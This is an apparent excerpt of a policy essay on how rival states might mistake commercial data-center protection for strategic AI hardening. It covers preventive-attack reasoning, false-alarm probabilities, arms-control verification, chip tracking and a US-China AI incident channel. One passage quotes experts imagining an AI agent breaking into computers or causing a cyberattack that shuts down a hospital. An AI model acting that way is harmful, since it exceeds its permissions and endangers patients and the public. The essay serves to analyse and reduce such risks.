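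Two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, consider outright war less likely. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what might lead a state to attack before the balance of power shifts against it. Import AI, a newsletter that quotes the study, lists four variables. The first three are the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of acting and the costs of acting, which correspond roughly to *L*, *e* and *C*. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A leader who thinks so may reason that the costs of war will come anyway, and therefore judge *C* to be smaller.

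The current version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent someone else's. MAIM is mainly about the second case, in which a state that is behind attacks the leader. If the study is right, a false alarm might be more dangerous for a data center in the country trying to catch up than for one in the leading country.

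### What a refusal to talk would prove

Under Hendrycks and Khoja's test, hardening confirms hostile intent and can justify stronger measures when a rival also refuses to talk and keeps going despite the early steps of escalation. This seems to protect commercial operators, since an innocent owner would get a chance to explain.

The protection depends on how often innocent owners refuse. No published study seems to cover this, but owners could have business reasons to refuse. A cloud company may have promised its customers confidentiality, and a developer may not want competitors to learn which chips it has bought. Either might hesitate to show a foreign government its floor plans. Delaney notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI, so a company could refuse access even if the US government were willing to negotiate.

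If 90 percent of strategic sites and 60 percent of commercial ones would refuse to disclose anything, a refusal would raise the chance that the buried site was strategic from 2 percent to about 3 percent. If only 5 percent of commercial sites would refuse, a refusal would raise that chance to about 27 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja's test therefore works much better if disclosure is already routine and easy.

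*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the MAIM paper, suggests that AI systems could inspect a project's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement. A company would have less to fear from this kind of disclosure than from a visit by foreign officials, though the post says it still needs technical work.

The same post says that states could use their ability to sabotage a project as leverage to demand transparency. Abecassis considers a similar claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* circular, because a state needs transparency to know whether a project has crossed the red line, but would get it by threatening to punish a crossing it can't yet see.

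A government that hardens its data centers and refuses to explain them may not be seeking dominance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems and infrastructure more resilient, and says explicitly that the strategy isn't meant to win the race. Wildeford and Delaney describe another option that would keep a decisive American victory possible, in which the United States hardens its AI projects, makes them difficult for outsiders to assess and promises massive retaliation for any attack. Delaney's later article also lists early hardening among the policies for people who would rather the United States race than accept MAIM. A Chinese analyst could therefore find support in American policy writing for either a peaceful or an aggressive interpretation of the same hardened data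 center.

Hendrycks and Khoja's test is about how a state behaves, so one company's refusal shouldn't count as proof. That helps a company whose government is willing to talk, but much less if the rival state assumes that the government controls the company.

### Why spying and hacking are likelier than missiles

Delaney's list of possible Chinese responses starts with cyberattacks and ends with nuclear weapons, with likelihood falling steeply down the list. States already hack one another routinely, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would break with current practice. The American think tank CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer artificial general intelligence if China gets it first.

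A state needs very little evidence to justify a low-cost operation. Suppose a covert cyber operation costs a hundredth as much as a missile strike and prevents 5 percent of the feared loss. With *L* still at 100 times the cost of a missile strike, the threshold is 0.2 percent. In the invented country, every data center has a 0.5 percent chance of being strategic before anyone has looked at it, so all 1,000 would exceed the threshold. A false alarm would mostly affect which ones the hackers tried first.

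In practice, governments would have to be more selective. The 2026 modeler points out that a cyberattack often reveals the weakness it exploits, which the defender can then fix, so a government might save its best tools for sites it was surer about. It would also have to consider that the victim might identify it and retaliate.

A false alarm could prompt spying, and the spying could then correct it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities makes an agreement harder to reach, and that spies inside the rival's leading project would reduce that uncertainty. A source inside a company could report that its new bunker was for bank records. The benefit would disappear if the company caught the spy and tightened its security.

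Covert sabotage is more likely to add to the confusion. It can serve as a warning only if the owner recognizes it as sabotage, and data-center equipment often breaks on its own. An owner who found a damaged turbine might blame the manufacturer and buy a spare for purely commercial reasons. The government behind the sabotage could then conclude that the owner had understood the warning and was hardening the site in defiance of it, and become more suspicious of the site. There is no documented case of this.

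## What could show that protection is commercial?

A company can't convince a rival government that its new walls protect bank records just by saying so, because the owner of a strategically hardened site could say the same. The company needs evidence that such an owner would struggle to produce, and it has to share that evidence without helping someone attack the building.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) points to two properties to explain why states have managed to limit some technologies with both civilian and military uses but not others. The first is *distinguishability*, or how easily an observer can tell the civilian use from the military one. When the two uses look alike, a state has to monitor its rival more closely to catch cheating. The second is *integration*, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Letting inspectors in is riskier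 when the technology is widely used, because inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles to an agreement (long-range ballistic missiles) | States need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them (nuclear technology) |
| **Many uses** | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections (warships) | A "dead zone" in which agreements almost never emerge (anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons) |

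Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, for example, limited battleships without inspections, because heavy armor and large guns made a battleship easy to recognize in a shipyard. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed in the 1980s. A satellite built for another purpose could also be used as a weapon, and American officials feared that inspectors would learn too much about other American space systems. Vaynman and Volpe did the classification themselves, using case studies, and they accept that politics and the balance of power also matter.

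Their tests of distinguishability are easy to apply to data centers, although their set covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. The tests cover whether the commercial and strategic versions look different, whether people build them differently, whether owners deploy them differently, and how fast one can become the other. By all four tests, generators and fences at a commercial site are hard to tell apart from strategic hardening. A very large new cluster under a mountain is much easier to distinguish because it looks unusual and takes years to build.

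Integration is high in either case. One building can hold a hospital's records, a bank's payments and an AI company's experiments, and an inspector might learn about all of them. Ordinary data-center protection therefore seems to belong in the dead zone, while the buried cluster is closer to a battleship. If so, states might be able to agree on rules for burying data centers, even though they could never do so for generators.

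Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about controls on AI itself because any sign of military use would probably be hidden in source code that states would refuse to show. A data center's concrete structure is easier to inspect than code, at least before the roof is built.

### Openness that helps an attacker

An owner with nothing to hide may still have good reason to keep inspectors out. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an arms control agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that it gives the inspecting state a military advantage. The paper concludes that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because its government thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction kept inspectors from reassuring the world that the weapons programs had ended, and so contributed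 to the 2003 war.

Their model covers a state that might secretly arm and a rival that might detect it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, a deal without inspections can hold only if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

where *λ* is the chance that the secret project succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects it if it hasn't succeeded yet. *S* is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance, *G* is what the cheater gains by succeeding rather than being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward that a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

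Suppose a state has promised not to harden its AI project, with *λ* at 5 percent, *G* at 100, *k* at 1 and *S* at 10. The temptation to cheat is 4. If satellites detect cheating 20 percent of the time, the expected loss is 2.4, less than the temptation, so the promise isn't credible. If inspections raise detection to 50 percent, the expected loss rises to 5.25 and the promise becomes credible.

But inspectors may also learn how to attack the site. Coe and Vaynman assume that this lets the inspecting state act more effectively, which reduces the total losses from a conflict. Avoiding conflict then leaves less value to share. If *S* fell from 10 to 6 and nothing else changed, the expected loss would be 3.15, and the deal would fail despite the better monitoring.

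The model leaves out false alarms, the error that matters most here. The rival can miss a cheater but never mistakes an innocent state for one. If an innocent state had a 2 percent chance of causing a false alarm each month, and the first alarm ended the deal, the deal would have a 22 percent chance of collapsing within a year. An agreement about data centers would therefore need a way to question an alarm before acting on it.

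The trade-off is especially awkward for data centers because some of the best evidence that protection is commercial is the equipment an owner has left exposed. Under MAIM, that information would reassure a rival that expects to be able to sabotage the site, but it would also help a criminal or a country already bombing the operator. A cloud company might also refuse a visit because its protection is worse than its customers think, much as Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because they would have revealed weaknesses in its forces.

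### Certificates, contracts and surveys

The table compares seven kinds of evidence. The entries are the author's judgments. "Available" means that someone could produce the evidence now, whether or not the United States and China have agreed to exchange it.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would expose | How an owner could mislead | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design standards and audit certificates | The equipment follows a common commercial design | Little, if the full audit stays private | Meet the standard and harden other parts | Yes |
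| Insurer and customer requirements | Someone outside the project wanted the protection | Prices, contract terms, customers' names | Use a state-owned insurer or a cooperative customer | Yes, but usually confidential |
| Advance notice of construction | The owner had a plan before anyone complained | Location and timing | Describe the visible parts and omit the rest | Yes, through permits in some countries |
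| Declared thresholds for burial or air defense | Whether a project crosses an agreed line | Size and general layout | Split one cluster among smaller halls | No |
| Site visits | Layout and construction on the day | Weak points, and staff whom spies could recruit | Show only part of the site, or change it later | Yes, if the owner consents |
| Chip-location checks | Roughly where the chips are | How many chips the owner has, and where | Copy a chip's secret key to another device | Partly |
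| Verification of what chips are running | Whether they are training a model or serving users | Research secrets and customer data | Leave some chips out of the system | Only with physical access, and not yet in a form rivals have agreed to trust |

Uptime Institute tier certificates cover power and cooling, so they can't explain a blast wall. A certificate does show that the features it covers came as a set, so an analyst who sees five of them has reason not to count them as five separate clues. It doesn't show that the site is commercial, because strategic owners can follow the same standard.

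A contract is better evidence of motive. An insurer might refuse to cover a building near a war unless the owner shields it, or a bank might require a second site before it signs. If the contract is older than the dispute and the owner would lose money by ignoring it, a rival has some reason to believe that the protection is commercial. The contract is less convincing when the state owns the insurer or the main customer. It also can't rule out a second motive, since a government might welcome a stronger AI site even if an insurer required the protection.

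Industry statistics might be more useful than either kind of document. An annual survey of how many commercial owners use blast-resistant or buried construction could correct an analyst's outdated figures for every site without revealing any site's layout. A trade body could run it much as Uptime runs its outage surveys. The trade body's members would have an interest in making heavy protection look normal, so an independent reviewer would need to check a sample of the answers.

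### Notices and thresholds

If an owner announces its construction plans in advance, foreign analysts can check them against satellite images. The owner might say, for example, that it will build three halls with 40 generators and finish the roofs by June. But innocent projects often depart from their plans, as Khazna's announcement about its steel structures and xAI's extra turbines showed, so owners would have to update their notices and analysts would have to treat occasional mismatches as normal.

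Governments could agree to notify each other only of protection above a threshold, such as putting more than 100 megawatts of computing underground or stationing air-defense missiles mainly to protect an AI cluster. The 80-megawatt Lefdal site would be exempt, as would the much smaller data centers that Russia may bury, but a buried cluster the size of Amazon's in Indiana would far exceed the limit. No government is known to have proposed such a threshold, but one would supply a definition that the MAIM paper's proposal not to fortify AI projects currently lacks.

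The obvious way around a power threshold is to build a dozen linked halls of 90 megawatts each. A better rule would add up the power of underground halls that can work on the same computing job, but the links between them are hard to see in satellite images. Suppliers' documents could help, since the halls would need unusually fast network connections. The threshold would also become outdated as better chips do more computing per megawatt. Setting a threshold for air defense is harder, because one air-defense battery can protect both a data center and the port beside it.

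States could at least check burial largely on their own, using the methods for detecting underground construction that Scher and Thiergart mention. In this respect, a burial threshold is more like the naval treaties than the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons, though shipyards were easier to observe than the inside of a mountain.

### What visitors could see

A visitor can measure things that a satellite can't. American visitors concluded from the size and layout of the tunnels at Kumchang-ri that they didn't suit a plutonium reactor. But a host can undermine a visit by limiting where people go, as the Biopreparat case shows.

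Engineers from a third country could measure a data center's walls, count its generators and note which cooling equipment stands in the open, without looking inside the servers. The owner could cover the racks and keep the engineers away from customers' equipment. They would still learn a good deal about how to disrupt the site, and Coe and Vaynman warn that spies among the inspectors could recruit sources or gather information for a strike.

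One way to reduce that risk is to limit how long inspections last. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, Washington and Moscow accepted very intrusive inspections for a limited period, then went back to relying on their own intelligence. Vaynman and Volpe think the time limit made the security risk easier to accept. The same approach could suit data centers, because walls are easiest to measure before they are finished and rarely change much afterward. One visit during construction, followed by satellite images, might settle most questions about the structure. Soldiers or interceptors could still arrive later, but those are easier to see from outside.

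Some states have accepted inspections because they expected inspections to make them safer. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They also recognized that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. A data-center operator that believed a foreign government might sabotage its site could accept inspections for a similar reason. But inspectors at a cloud company would be working around its customers' confidential data, whereas nuclear inspectors saw little outside the nuclear industry.

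### Finding the chips and checking their work

A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers of cable away. This could show that a company's chips are in the declared country, but not whether they are in a bunker or the office block above it. An owner who extracted the key could also use a decoy to answer while the chip is elsewhere.

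*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, 2026) proposes a much broader way to track chips, as part of an agreement led by the United States and China to halt progress toward superintelligence. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power-consumption data, whistleblowers and *challenge inspections*, which are inspections of suspicious sites at another party's request. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

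Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing, starting with whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually do much of this checking, but members of the agreement would still have to develop them. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement.

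Continuing access matters because training can be quick. The proposal would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach that limit. Huawei's Horinger campus, which Epoch estimates at 81,000 H100-equivalents, could reach it in about seven hours if all its chips worked on one job. An inspector visiting once a month could easily miss that run, even though monthly visits would be more than enough to notice a new wall.

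### An operator in a war zone

Suppose a cloud company runs a 20-megawatt data center in a country under drone attack. Its customers are mostly banks and hospitals, but it also rents chips to a few AI developers. The company wants to build blast walls around the server halls and outdoor equipment, and an 8-megawatt second site in another region. It worries that a foreign government outside the war might mistake these plans for strategic hardening.

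Before construction starts, the company could announce that it is adding walls because of the strikes, and give the planned size and opening date of the second site. It could say that the new site will hold copies of customers' data and take over payments and patient records in an emergency. It could add that it is building nothing underground and has no air-defense missiles. It should leave out the strength of the walls, the cable routes and the order in which systems would switch over, because the country attacking it will read the announcement too.

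The company's insurer and its own government could see more than outsiders can. The insurer needs an engineering report to set the premium, and the regulator may need the drawings. The government could then give the worried foreign government a summary, including the number of AI chips at each site, and offer a visit by engineers from a neutral country while the walls are being built. The company probably couldn't arrange this itself, because it has no standing with a foreign intelligence service and may have promised its customers confidentiality.

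After the drone strikes in the invented country, a site with blast-resistant construction had a 2 percent chance of being strategic. Suppose 80 percent of commercial owners would make such an announcement, but 60 percent of strategic owners would copy it because it is easy to make. The announcement would reduce the chance only slightly, to about 1.5 percent. If 90 percent of commercial sites and 20 percent of strategic ones would pass the neutral engineers' visit, passing would reduce the chance further, to about 0.3 percent.

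In the earlier example, a fully effective missile strike looked worthwhile above 1 percent and a cheap cyber operation above 0.2 percent. Both would still look worthwhile after the announcement alone, but only the cyber operation would after the visit.

The second site would probably cause most of the remaining doubt. The company says it is for payments and patient records, but the AI developers could store a checkpoint there and continue training if they lost the first site. A foreign analyst could estimate from the cooling equipment that the second site can't run everything the first one does, but that wouldn't show which work would get priority in an emergency. The home government might also take over some of the capacity, even if the owner has described its own plans honestly. Russia, for example, has decreed that commercial operators set aside 10 percent of their capacity.

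### Why commercial protection doesn't make the computing harmless

Even if the neutral engineers were right that the walls were built for commercial reasons, the company could still be renting its chips to someone with a dangerous project. A certificate of commercial protection covers only the reasons for the concrete and the generators, not what the customers are training. The owner itself may not know what they are training.

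Ordinary protection could even suit a government that wanted AI dominance. Building above ground is faster, and an undefended site attracts less suspicion. Microsoft's Atlanta campus would pass almost any test of commercial protection, even though it probably trains models for OpenAI. A rival that took a certificate of commercial protection as a general assurance would be wrongly reassured.

An engineer can support a claim that a data center's walls meet an insurer's requirement, but not that the data center is peaceful. Any certificate should therefore specify what the auditor examined and when. Both governments would also need to assess the computing separately, with its own inspectors and evidence.

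If a rival could reliably confirm that a bunker's chips only served chatbot users, it would have much less reason to care about the bunker. Verifying what the chips are used for would therefore address more of the rival's concern than verifying the bunker's physical protection, but it is harder and reveals more information. For now, states could clear up some misunderstandings about protection, but they could not resolve the larger disagreement about what the chips are for.

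### The US–China incident channel

The arrangement that Presidents Trump and Xi made in September 2026 is the closest thing to an official place for such questions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the Super Intelligence Dialogue, for talks on risks and benefits, and a separate communication channel for "SI incidents" (SI is the administration's term for AI). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version, which uses "AI incidents" instead. Neither statement mentions questions about data centers or their protection.

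Washington and Beijing have agreed to a channel for AI incidents but have not publicly defined an incident. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement did not say when the channel would start or what each side would have to share. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to deal with events. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, and Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A foreign government that notices a new blast wall would have no such event to report.

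The channel may not be working yet. Treasury Secretary Bessent didn't say whether it was operational when he described the plans on November 10, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November 27.

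Questions about facilities would fit better in the dialogue than in the incident channel, because the two governments could discuss the risk of misreading a data center before anything happens. An incident channel is closer to what Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies in the dead zone, where they would manage what states do rather than what they own. They acknowledge the drawback that a state can respond only after the damage is done. In a false alarm about hardening, that damage could be the sabotage that the channel was supposed to prevent.

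Adding questions about facilities might need only a short text, but Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Triolo expects the incident channel to need technical staff and says its durability will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. Questions about buildings would also risk exposing sensitive information, because a government that asks about an excavation reveals that it is watching the site and perhaps how much it can see. Officials might therefore begin with sites that commercial satellites have already photographed.
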